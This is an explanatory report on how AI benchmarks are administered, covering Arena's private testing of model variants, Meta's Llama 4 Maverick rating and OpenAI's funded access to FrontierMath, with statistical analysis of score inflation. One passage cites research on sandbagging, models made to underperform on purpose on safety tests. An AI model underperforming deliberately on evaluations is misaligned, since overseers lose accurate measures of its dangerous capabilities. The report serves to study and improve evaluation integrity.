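# Independent Administration of AI Benchmarks: Can the Rules Made for Financial Benchmarks Prevent Gaming and Developer Influence?

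## Who runs AI benchmarks, and why does it matter?

An AI benchmark is a fixed procedure for scoring a system's behaviour so that people can compare systems. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, trace the word to land surveying, where a "bench mark" was a groove used as a reference point for measuring elevations. An AI benchmark consists of questions or tasks, called items, which usually come with the correct answers. A scorer, which may be a program, a person or another AI model, marks the responses, and a metric combines the marks into a number. The simplest metric is the percentage of items the system got right.

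A benchmark's administrator is the body that controls its test items, method, operation and the publication of results. In AI, the developer (the company or group whose model is being tested) often does some or all of this work. Finance had a similar arrangement with LIBOR, an interest rate that banks helped set while holding contracts that depended on it. After a scandal, regulators put such rates under independent administrators. Whether similar rules would help with AI scores depends first on which stages of producing a score a developer can influence.

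### How a score is made

One example is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions with four possible answers each. OpenAI reported a score of 85.7% for GPT-5, its flagship model of August 2025. That score, about 170 correct answers, depends on quite a few decisions.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that the organisation that designs a benchmark determines which capabilities it measures, how hard the items are and when to retire the test. If the organisation publishes the items, it risks contamination, which means that the items or their answers end up in a model's training data. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) cites interviews by The Markup, an investigative newsroom, which revealed that many widely used benchmarks are years old, so their items have had plenty of time to get into training data. The usual defence is a held-out set of items that the administrator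 keeps secret from developers. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, includes one such set of 657 office-automation tasks in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The secrecy is weaker when the administrator tests a closed model, because it normally has to send the items to servers that the developer runs or has approved.

Before a model is released, only its developer can choose which version is tested. After release, outsiders can choose too, but they still depend on whatever copy a company serves them. In a podcast interview, *Artificial Analysis: The Independent Ratings Agency of AI*, George Cameron and Micah Hill-Smith described their company's "mystery shopper" policy, under which staff register accounts under other domain names so that a developer cannot recognise the tester and supply a different model. A more mundane problem with open models, which anyone may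 host, is that hosts may run the same model differently. For a newsletter article on why benchmarking is hard, Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation, ran the same open models through several hosting companies. Some hosts cut responses short, and one ignored the setting for how much reasoning the model should do.

The model then takes the test through a harness, the software and settings that control its prompts, tools, time and computing budget. Developers set the harness for the scores they report, and outside evaluators set their own. Even plain multiple-choice tests have no agreed harness. Epoch AI found three different prompts and three default temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's output is) among four public implementations of GPQA Diamond. These differences seem to matter little on this benchmark, because one open model's average score ranged from 74%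 to 80% across settings, which is within chance variation for so short a test.

Harnesses matter far more where a model works through a long task with tools. Epoch AI found that switching the harness alone made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair problems. Computing limits also affect results. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, Anthropic's engineers found that generous limits let an agent solve problems it could not solve before, while tight limits favoured agents that wrote lean code. Either kind of limit is reasonable, but they test different things, and readers cannot tell from a single published score which one the tester chose.

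Whoever runs a benchmark also has to decide how to handle technical failures. When OpenAI evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models, it ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of infrastructure trouble, leaving out 4.6% of the benchmark. Artificial Analysis retries a failed question up to 30 times and withholds results compromised by persistent failures.

A short program can score GPQA by finding the chosen letter. Scoring free-form work takes something like judgement, so administrators often use another AI model, and one developer's model may end up scoring that developer's own models or its rivals'. For its test of long business projects, Artificial Analysis draws its scorers from a panel of three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to reduce bias towards any one family. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international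 network of government AI institutes, recommends checking automated scorers against human judgement on a representative sample.

If the score is part of an index, someone must also choose the weights. Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines nine benchmarks in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), with each category weighted at 25%. If one model leads on coding and another on science, changing the weights can reverse their order even if neither model's answers change.

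The last decision is whether to publish the results. Developers decide this for their own tests, and the procedure itself does not require them to publish a disappointing result.

Despite this discretion, the one direct comparison of published and independent scores on GPQA Diamond is fairly reassuring. Epoch AI compared the published scores of eight leading models from 2023 to 2025 with its own runs and found no statistically significant difference for any of them. Its score for GPT-5 was 84.5%, which differed from the published score by two or three questions. But the comparison covered only one model per developer on one benchmark, and Epoch AI's standard errors were 2 to 3.2 percentage points, so it would have missed an exaggeration of less than about four points. Epoch AI also measured 55% for a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for which Anthropic claimed 65%, a gap it attributes to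 evaluation settings. The comparison suggests that crude misreporting is rare on simple tests, but it has little bearing on tests where the score depends mostly on the harness.

### Kinds of administrator

Developers administer some of the best-known benchmarks. OpenAI wrote HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, and an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, grades the responses even when Artificial Analysis runs the test. University groups run others. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Stanford's HELM, which tests many models under standard conditions and on several metrics. Epoch AI, a non-profit, runs both its own benchmarks and other people's.

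Artificial Analysis is a commercial evaluator. Its subscription page offers access to data from $417 a month per seat and custom benchmarking for larger clients, and states that providers cannot pay for results, changes of method or a listing. According to the notes to the podcast interview, the clients for private benchmarking include AI companies, so the firm earns money from the industry it ranks even if no company pays for its rank. Dave and colleagues mention this kind of conflict of interest as a general hazard for evaluators. In an industry consortium, the members share control. One example is MLCommons, which brings together technology companies and academics and publishes tests of computing speed and AI safety. AI Alliance's *Glossary of Terms* takes definitions from MLCommons' early safety benchmark.

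Governments have started running AI benchmarks more recently. *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) sets out a blind-testing programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American measurement agency. Outside organisations contribute unpublished datasets, developers volunteer their models, and NIST does the testing. According to the overview, NIST posts results for every system a developer submits, together with the developer's name, so developers cannot choose which of those results to publish. The programme is still new, with three specialised tasks, such as recognising public-safety events in images, and a list of models that so far contains a single example entry.

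Several bodies often share the administrator's role. Ai2, a research institute, wrote the instruction-following benchmark IFBench, and Artificial Analysis ran it as part of its index. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which Kenya's AI Safety Institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. There is no record of Kenya running a model. The paper defines an evaluation as independent if evaluators can use their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and report what they find, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure. It adds that evaluators must be able to repeat the tests and continue testing over time. Judging independence by this definition requires knowing which stages an outside body controlled, not just whether it took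 part.

### Benchmarks and wider safety evaluations

A benchmark gives a repeatable score. A safety evaluation may include benchmarks, but it usually uses other methods too. The NAAIMES guidance distinguishes automated tests from methods such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and human uplift studies, which measure whether people do a task better with the AI than with, for example, an internet search. These methods depend more on the testers' skill and on what the developer lets them see, and two competent teams may reach different findings. An audit can also examine how a company governs its own risks.

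Independence is a concern in both kinds of testing, since a developer may control the test conditions and the release of the findings. If anything, outsiders have less access in safety work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that, as of December 2025, participation in third-party assessment was voluntary and concentrated among a few developers, and most evaluators could only send queries to a model and read its replies, without access to its inner workings. System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, sometimes did not name the evaluators.

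### What depends on the scores

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) lists the people who use scores: engineers improving a model, buyers choosing one, operators and regulators deciding whether it is ready for use, researchers, and journalists reporting on the state of AI. Marketing is the most visible use. In their 2025 release materials, xAI reported 87.5% on GPQA Diamond for Grok 4, Google reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5. These scores are within two points of each other, but with 198 items and a true success rate of 85%, the standard error from chance alone is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 198), or about 2.5 points, so the order of the three models on this test means very little. Developers evidently still value such scores. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to score highly on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of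 abstract puzzles.

There is little evidence on how benchmarks affect purchasing. Artificial Analysis claims that thousands of enterprises consult its site daily when choosing AI products, but this is the company's own account. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft guidance in January 2026, NIST also expects good evaluation to inform procurement. But when Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer scientists about how they pick models, seven relied mainly on recommendations from peers and five had barely heard of the rankings. Interviews with eight academics cannot show how corporate buyers choose.

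The case that benchmarks influence investment rests mostly on argument and history. Dave and colleagues reason that high scorers attract capital, which makes a high score worth more effort to obtain. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts that poor results on a speech benchmark in 1987 contributed to a long shortage of AI funding, and that a neural network's success on the image benchmark ImageNet in 2012 started the deep-learning boom. Artificial Analysis names JPMorgan, Citi and the Bank of England among the organisations that publicly refer to its work. Such references put scores in front of people who move money, but they do not prove that a score affected any investment.

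Scores and related tests also inform safety decisions. Dave and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have tied deployment decisions to capability thresholds. Under such a policy, the developer defines a level of dangerous ability, tests for it, and commits to stronger safeguards if the model reaches it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached its threshold for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The company that ran the tests was also the one that had to apply the protections. The law often lets developers assess their own models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions and found that 90 record self-assessment and 30 allow an independent third party, with some overlap.

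### Why a developer may want a low score

A high coding score helps sell a model, but a developer may prefer a low score on a test of whether the model can help someone build a weapon, because a high score can delay the model's release or add to its costs. European law can also give developers a reason to prefer low scores for general ability because, as Eriksson and colleagues explain, benchmarks help determine which models count as posing "systemic risk", a classification that carries extra duties.

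Most ways to lower a score are the reverse of ways to raise it. NAAIMES warns that an evaluation may seriously underestimate a model without proper elicitation, which means finding the prompts, tools and settings that bring out what the model can do. A developer that spent months on elicitation for a coding benchmark and an afternoon on it for a weapons test would get flattering results on both without falsifying anything. Eriksson and colleagues also cite research showing that people can make a model underperform on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. They point to evidence that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability, so a developer can present a more powerful model as a safer one. These studies show that such distortions are possible, but not that a developer has deliberately lowered a danger score.

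A developer could raise or lower a benchmark score in three ways. It could manipulate what goes into the test, for example by training on the items or by submitting a model that differs from the one customers get. It could run several tests or variants and publish only the favourable results, as researchers have described on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by visitors' votes. It could also influence the scoring through money, ownership or control of the test conditions. This last threat became a public concern when it emerged that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems.

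## How does choosing which results to publish raise a score?

A developer can raise its score by publishing only the best of several results, even if every number it publishes is accurate, whereas a bank that manipulated LIBOR had to submit a misleading rate. This is partly because chance affects every measured score, and it has usually raised the highest of several scores more than the rest. The best-studied example is Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena and now called Arena), a website that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023.

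### How votes become a rating

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, and two unnamed models answer it. The visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Arena calls each comparison a battle. Visitors therefore write the questions and score the answers, so developers have no fixed list of questions to train on.

A plain win rate would be unfair to a model that happened to meet strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also serves to rate players in sports and online games. It gives each model i a positive strength π_i, and the probability that model i beats model j is:

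P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

A program finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Arena then converts these strengths to a scale like the one used in chess, where the rating of a model with strength π is 400 × log₁₀(π) plus a constant. Only differences between ratings matter. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its battles against the lower-rated model, and a model with a 16-point lead about 52%.

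Ratings need many votes to become stable. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site's policy as of late October 2026, sets a minimum of 1,000 votes and says most models need more. The method also depends on the votes being a fair sample of how each model performs. If a developer can see several ratings and discard the low ones, the published rating no longer comes from a fair sample.

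### The private tests

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels and see the results privately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined how developers used this option. It combined several sets of records covering about 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 developers, mostly between January 2024 and April 2025. Private models do not appear on the public leaderboard, so the researchers also collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025, along with the anonymous models' answers about their identity.

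The researchers found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for image understanding, for a total of 43. The researchers found one private variant from Reka, a small startup, and none from academic groups.

Singh and colleagues suspect that the practice began before the period their data covers. In November 2024 a Google model took first place, an OpenAI model replaced it six days later, and a new Google model regained the lead the next day. They argue that a developer could hardly lead twice in one week without testing several variants at once. This is weaker evidence than the count of private models, because Google might have had two updates ready.

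The lead researchers had a stake in the findings because they worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They started the study after noticing that one of those models seemed to get few battles. Their co-authors included researchers at Princeton, Stanford and other universities. The count of 27 comes from observing the site, and Arena did not dispute it in its published reply. But the researchers could not see the scores of other companies' private variants, so the count shows how many chances Meta had to choose, not how much it gained.

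To measure a gain directly, the researchers submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, in March 2025 without telling Arena that they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 21 points either way, so chance could easily produce a 17-point gap. That gap was still enough to move a model past four competitors, and a developer that can hide the lower score benefits by keeping only the higher one.

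They also entered two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, that had done well on different internal tests. The versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. If the margins of error are the usual 95% intervals, this gap is a little over twice its standard error, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version.

### How much luck can add

Basic statistics gives the size of the luck effect. The numbers that follow are an illustration and do not measure what any developer gained.

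Suppose a developer submits N identical variants. All have the same true rating μ, and each measured rating equals μ plus a random error with standard error σ. If the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the expected rating of the best-scoring variant is:

E(best of N) = μ + σ × e_N

Here e_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. The first few variants bring most of the benefit, and going from 27 to 50 adds only about 0.25.

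σ depends on the number of votes. Suppose each variant gets 2,000 votes and wins about half of its battles against opponents with well-established ratings. The standard error of its win rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 2,000), or about 1.1 percentage points. Near a 50% win rate, one percentage point corresponds to about 7 rating points, so σ is about 8 points. On average, the highest score among ten identical variants is about 12 points too high, and the highest among 27 is about 16 points too high.

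If each variant received only 1,000 votes, σ would be about 11 points and the 95% margin of error about ±22 points, close to the margins in Cohere's experiment. The best of 27 variants would then gain about 22 points.

Fresh votes reduce this error. The chosen variant was probably lucky in its first 2,000 votes, but it has no reason to be lucky in the next ones. If n new votes join the original 2,000, the expected error shrinks to:

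16 × 2,000 / (2,000 + n)

With 2,000 fresh votes, the error halves to 8 points, and reducing it to 2 points takes about 14,000. If the administrator discards the original votes and counts only fresh ones, the expected error is immediately zero, no matter how many variants the developer tried.

### Arena's reply

In its reply to the paper, Arena argued that private testing has a minimal effect on scores. It estimated a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrive. The formula above gives about 14 points for 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, so Arena's figure is plausible.

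Arena objected most to the claim that private testing could add 100 points or more. It said this number came from a simulation in which the researchers had picked the spread between variants arbitrarily, so the number reflected nothing about the site. The paper is also inconsistent. In a revised version, a summary box gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from twenty. The two figures cannot both describe the same simulation, because adding variants cannot lower the expected maximum.

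Luck alone could hardly produce either number. A gain of 50 points from twenty variants requires ratings with a standard deviation of about 27 points, and a gain of 100 points from ten requires about 65. At 2,000 votes, chance accounts for a standard deviation of only about 8 points. The variants must differ in how much voters actually like them to produce gains as large as the paper's.

Arena's most important argument is that a benchmark should help people find the best model. If a developer tries several variants and releases the one that voters really prefer, its high rating is correct. To separate real preference from luck, suppose the true ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and chance adds a standard error of 8. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 8²), or about 21.5 points, and the top variant should score about 43 points above the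 average one. About 37 of those points are real and 6 are luck. Luck accounts for a smaller share of the lead when the variants differ more.

A correct rating can still give a misleading comparison between developers. Singh and colleagues simulated two families of models. Family A was slightly weaker on average, but its developer could test many variants and publish the best, while family B's developer could enter only one model. Family A ended up higher on the leaderboard. Someone choosing between the two published models can still rely on that ranking, but an investor would be wrong to read it as evidence that A's developer builds better models.

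Whether developers had equal access to private testing is disputed. Singh and colleagues described an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. Arena replied that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as Arena's system could handle. It said larger companies submitted more because they make more models. It counted nine pre-release tests for Cohere itself since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues counted four and attributed them all to the experiment. But Arena also promised in its reply that a future policy would explicitly allow developers to test multiple variants, so a smaller developer reading the earlier rules may well not have known this was allowed.

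### Who gets the battles

Arena also decides how often each model appears. Singh and colleagues found that single models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while Reka's peak was 3.3%. Arena said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

More battles make a rating more precise but do not in themselves raise it, and Arena reweights the votes to correct for unequal sampling. But more battles also give the developer data. A company that runs its own model for Arena receives every prompt that visitors send to that model, whereas a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers may have to ask Arena for a 20% sample. Private variants bring in even more prompts, and Cohere's share of the total rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

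Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%. An early version of their paper put the share for open models at 8.8%, but Arena objected that the true figure was 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions. The lower figure covered fully open-source models and left out models such as Llama, which anyone can download under a more restrictive licence. The revised paper gives 8.9% for the first group and 29.7% for the second, a total of 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

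Singh and colleagues also criticised how Arena retired models. Its official list had 47 retired models, but they found 205 that had almost stopped appearing in battles. This affected 80% of closed models and 87.8% of open-weight ones. Retirement can distort ratings because visitors' questions change over time. The researchers simulated four models that first faced mostly one kind of task and then mostly another. When they removed one model halfway through, the order of the others changed. Reweighting cannot fully solve this problem because there are no votes from battles that a retired model never fought.

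### Tuning a model to the voters

A developer can also use Arena data to make a model that voters like. In January 2025, Arena visitors repeated word for word 7.3% of the prompts that Cohere had received in December 2024. To see how much such data might help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. They tested the versions on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the scorer and a small Llama model as the opponent.

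| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled (the paper's much-quoted 112% gain), but general knowledge did not improve. Arena fairly objected that the test used a fixed set of prompts and an AI scorer, with no human votes, so it does not support a claim about Arena itself. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings correlate very closely with Arena's, but a correlation across ordinary models does not guarantee that a model trained on Arena data would gain as much with live voters. The experiment shows that a model can get much better at Arena-style prompts without getting better at other things.

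A similar case became public in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4. According to the encyclopaedia article *Arena (AI platform)*, Llama 4 Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on Arena, but the version tested there differed from the one Meta had released. In a statement that the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) quotes in part, Arena described the tested version as customised to appeal to human voters. The version's name included the word "Experimental", but Arena thought Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Arena released more than 2,000 battle results for people to inspect, said it would add the public version to the site, and promised to update its rules.

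The main problem with Maverick was that people took the experimental version's rating as information about a product that behaved differently. The rating itself may not have been due to luck. Arena's voters may have preferred the experimental version, and in that case more votes would only have confirmed its rating. Meta may have found that version through its 27 private tests, but nobody outside Meta and Arena can tell without the scores from those tests.

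Each of these practices needs a different remedy. Collecting fresh votes on the chosen variant removes the advantage it gained by luck. Giving developers equal access to private testing, or publishing every result, makes comparisons fairer when developers have several variants to choose from. A rule requiring the tested and released models to be identical would have addressed the substitution of Maverick. None of these measures stops a developer from tuning its released model to voters' tastes, because the votes for such a model are real.

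### What Arena changed

An earlier version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* allowed a developer to withdraw a private model before its rating had settled. A developer that waited received the rating and a sample of up to 20% of the votes. In its 2025 reply, Arena promised to mark a model's score as provisional if its developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The label would stay until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes after release.

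The rule that followed was broader but vaguer. LMArena's September 2025 policy applies a "preliminary" label to any model that was first tested anonymously, until the model has "enough" fresh votes (LMArena, 2025). Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists the label's introduction on 18 September 2025. The policy has no provision for discarding pre-release votes. If those votes still count, a model that loses its label after 2,000 fresh votes may keep half of the score advantage it first gained by luck.

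Arena can leave old votes out of a model's score. In July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four Arena leaderboards, using only votes from 1 July onwards. The changelog entry gives no reason, so the recalculation may have had nothing to do with private testing.

By April 2026 Arena had added rules that address the Maverick problem. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) allows a developer to put a model on the leaderboard before its general release, but only if the developer confirms in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. The developer must then release the model within two weeks. If the versions turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. The policy also forbids stopping the test of a public model once it has begun, but developers can still withdraw from private tests.

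Singh and colleagues had made five recommendations. Arena has adopted one of them in full and moved part of the way on another.

| Recommendation in the paper | Arena's policy in late October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every private variant, with no withdrawals | Developers get private results and may withdraw a variant |
| Set a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time | No fixed limit; multiple variants "subject to our system's constraints" |
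| Retire equal shares of closed and open models | No quotas |
| Choose battles to reduce uncertainty in the ratings | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments for user experience and the integrity of the leaderboard |
| List every retired model | A public list of retired models |

Arena has not adopted the other three. Two of them, publishing every score and limiting the number of private variants, would restrict selective publication most directly. Arena has a reason not to publish every score, since developers use private tests to improve unfinished models and might run fewer if every result became public. A cap on private variants would have a smaller drawback. In the earlier example, reducing the number of identical variants from 27 to three would cut the points gained by luck from 16 to between 6 and 7.

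Outsiders can't easily judge how well the changes have worked. Neither the policy nor the changelog entry on the preliminary tag shows how far ratings moved after release. Arena could check by calculating each model's rating separately from votes before and after release, then seeing whether the developers with the most private variants lost the most points. It has done similar work on other biases, as in May 2026, when it found that voters in one type of battle favoured the answer on the left and corrected the ratings. Outside researchers may not have the data to compare ratings before and after release, because Arena publishes only a fraction of its votes.

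### Arena as a business

Arena, formerly an academic project, became a company in April 2025 and raised $100 million the next month in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment office, according to Sacra, which analyses private companies. When announcing the funding, LMArena promised that the site would always be neutral and open.

LMArena began selling evaluations in September 2025. Its press release the following January named AI labs and other enterprises as its paying customers and listed OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with (LMArena, 2026). Its annualized revenue was then more than $30 million. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that it had reached $100 million by June.

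In October 2026 Arena raised another $200 million from investors led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures. The finance site HedgeCo.Net, in *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), put its valuation at $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January. Arena writes the rules for private testing while earning money from the industry whose models it ranks.

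## How do funding, ownership and control of the test conditions give developers influence?

Developers pay Arena for evaluations, but they do not own its votes. OpenAI had more control over FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours, and sometimes days, to solve. OpenAI paid for the benchmark, owned the problems and could read most of the solutions. Epoch AI, which produced the benchmark, could not name OpenAI publicly without its permission.

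### What OpenAI bought

The investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot of FrontierMath. Epoch AI then approached several potential funders for the full benchmark, and OpenAI agreed to pay. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It received the problems with their solutions, apart from a planned held-out set. Epoch AI could test any developer's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

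Epoch AI was free to report bad results for OpenAI, but OpenAI was the only developer that could run the benchmark whenever it liked and see exactly where its models went wrong.

Epoch AI asked for permission to name its sponsor before it announced FrontierMath in November 2024. It got permission only shortly before 20 December, the day OpenAI presented its o3 model. The Decoder reported OpenAI's claim that o3 solved 25.2% of the problems, compared with about 2% for the best earlier models. A new version of the FrontierMath paper, posted about seven hours before the presentation, acknowledged OpenAI's support, but Epoch AI did not yet explain who owned the problems or who could see them. For six weeks, outsiders had good reason to think that no developer could see the test, because Ars Technica had reported in November that the problems were kept unpublished so that AI companies could not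 train on them.

Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems believed the same. In January 2025 a contractor on the project complained about this in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Contributors had signed confidentiality agreements and been told not to discuss problems by email or put them in online editors, yet many did not know that a developer would receive their work. Some had heard that an AI lab was paying, but not which one. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, then apologized, writing that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing OpenAI's funding and access, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder (Fortune, 2025).

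A few days later Epoch AI also conceded that its contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. The contract therefore explains why contributors were not told OpenAI's name, but not why many of them did not know that a developer was involved.

### Promises about the data

Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Several commenters on the LessWrong post wanted this in writing. One contributor doubted that a written promise would help much, because outsiders could hardly check whether OpenAI had kept it.

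The promise also covered only part of the concern, because a developer can benefit from a benchmark without training on it. Researchers can run a difficult test on many small experimental models and use the results to decide which ideas to pursue. Commenters pointed out that an outside test of each finished model gives a developer much less of this guidance, because it happens only once, at the end.

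OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese denied this in a statement quoted by the Effective Altruism Forum user bruce, writing that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3. He added that OpenAI downloaded the problems long after it had frozen the training data, and looked at o3's results only after choosing the final version. One commenter's estimate that work on the problems began only around September 2024 makes this plausible. But nobody outside OpenAI has verified McAleese's account, and it does not cover later models.

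The held-out set was meant as a check that did not rely on trust. Besiroglu described it in January as unseen by OpenAI, but Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote at about the same time that it was still in development. Glazer thought the o3 score was legitimate but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it before running its own test. Epoch AI's full statement then described a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. This is less secure than a set OpenAI has not seen, because a developer with the questions could try to work out the answers itself.

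### Why o3 had two scores

On 18 April 2025, Epoch AI published its own result for the released version of o3. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported a score of about 10%, well below the figure OpenAI had announced in December. A smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, scored between 15% and 19%.

The two tests of o3 used different models. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, had tested a preview of o3 in December, and OpenAI later confirmed to the foundation that the public o3 was a different model with less computing available for each answer. The December score of over 25% also used an unusually large computing budget. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said when presenting o3 that the score came from "aggressive" settings. Epoch AI added that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness.

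The problems had also changed. OpenAI apparently used a version with 180 problems, and Epoch AI used a later one with 290. If the added problems were harder, o3's score would fall even with the same model and settings. But this can explain only part of the gap. OpenAI's score corresponds to about 45 correct answers out of 180. If the later version kept all 180 problems and o3 failed all 110 new ones, it would still have scored 45 out of 290, or 15.5%. Epoch AI's 10% corresponds to about 29 correct answers, so the model, the computing budget or the harness probably accounts for some of the difference.

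None of these explanations requires OpenAI to have misused the solutions. The low score is some evidence that the released model had not memorised them, because a model that had memorised most of the answers should have scored far above 10%. The score cannot settle whether the December preview had memorised them, because outsiders never tested that model on FrontierMath.

The announced score was still a poor guide to the product's performance. OpenAI chose the model version, computing budget, harness and publication date, and the model customers got four months later did much worse under Epoch AI's conditions. As with Meta's Maverick on Arena, the score may have been accurate for the version tested.

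OpenAI's o3-mini had a similar gap. It scored 32% by OpenAI's account and 11% in Epoch AI's harness, according to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a 2025 forum essay. OpenAI's score for o3-mini was thus higher than its December score for the larger o3, which suggests that OpenAI tested the two models under different conditions and that the two scores should not be compared. The essay also points out that the public cannot see the problems and so cannot tell whether a model solved the deep ones or the unexpectedly easy ones.

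### Did access to the problems help?

The held-out sets now allow a rough check. FrontierMath has a main set in three tiers of difficulty and a harder Tier 4, which OpenAI commissioned later. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had access in early 2026 to all 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, with their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the other 20 problems and their solutions.

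If access raised OpenAI's scores, its models should do better on the problems whose solutions it holds than on the others. Epoch AI has published this comparison for three models.

| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved in the held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4, either of two runs | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
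| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

The GPT-5 Pro counts come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Those for the next model come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, which found no evidence of overfitting (undue specialisation in the problems OpenAI could see). All three models did better on the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had not received. This is reassuring, but the three results are not independent confirmations, because they come from the same 48 problems.

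Access is unlikely to make a model worse, so the held-out Tier 4 problems may be easier. If they are, the comparison could hide a modest benefit from access. A rival's model could serve as a control. If a Google model also scored 30 points higher on the held-out problems, that would suggest they are easier and that OpenAI gained nothing from seeing the rest. If the Google model scored 50 points higher on them, that would suggest that access had helped OpenAI's models. Epoch AI already tests rivals' models on Tier 4, so it could make this comparison.

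On Tiers 1–3, by contrast, GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the 53 whose solutions were held out. Epoch AI found that this difference was not statistically significant. But with so few held-out problems, the standard error of the difference is about 7.6 points, so the result is compatible with anything from a five-point disadvantage to a 25-point advantage. The comparison also cannot show whether seeing the questions alone helped, because OpenAI had all of them.

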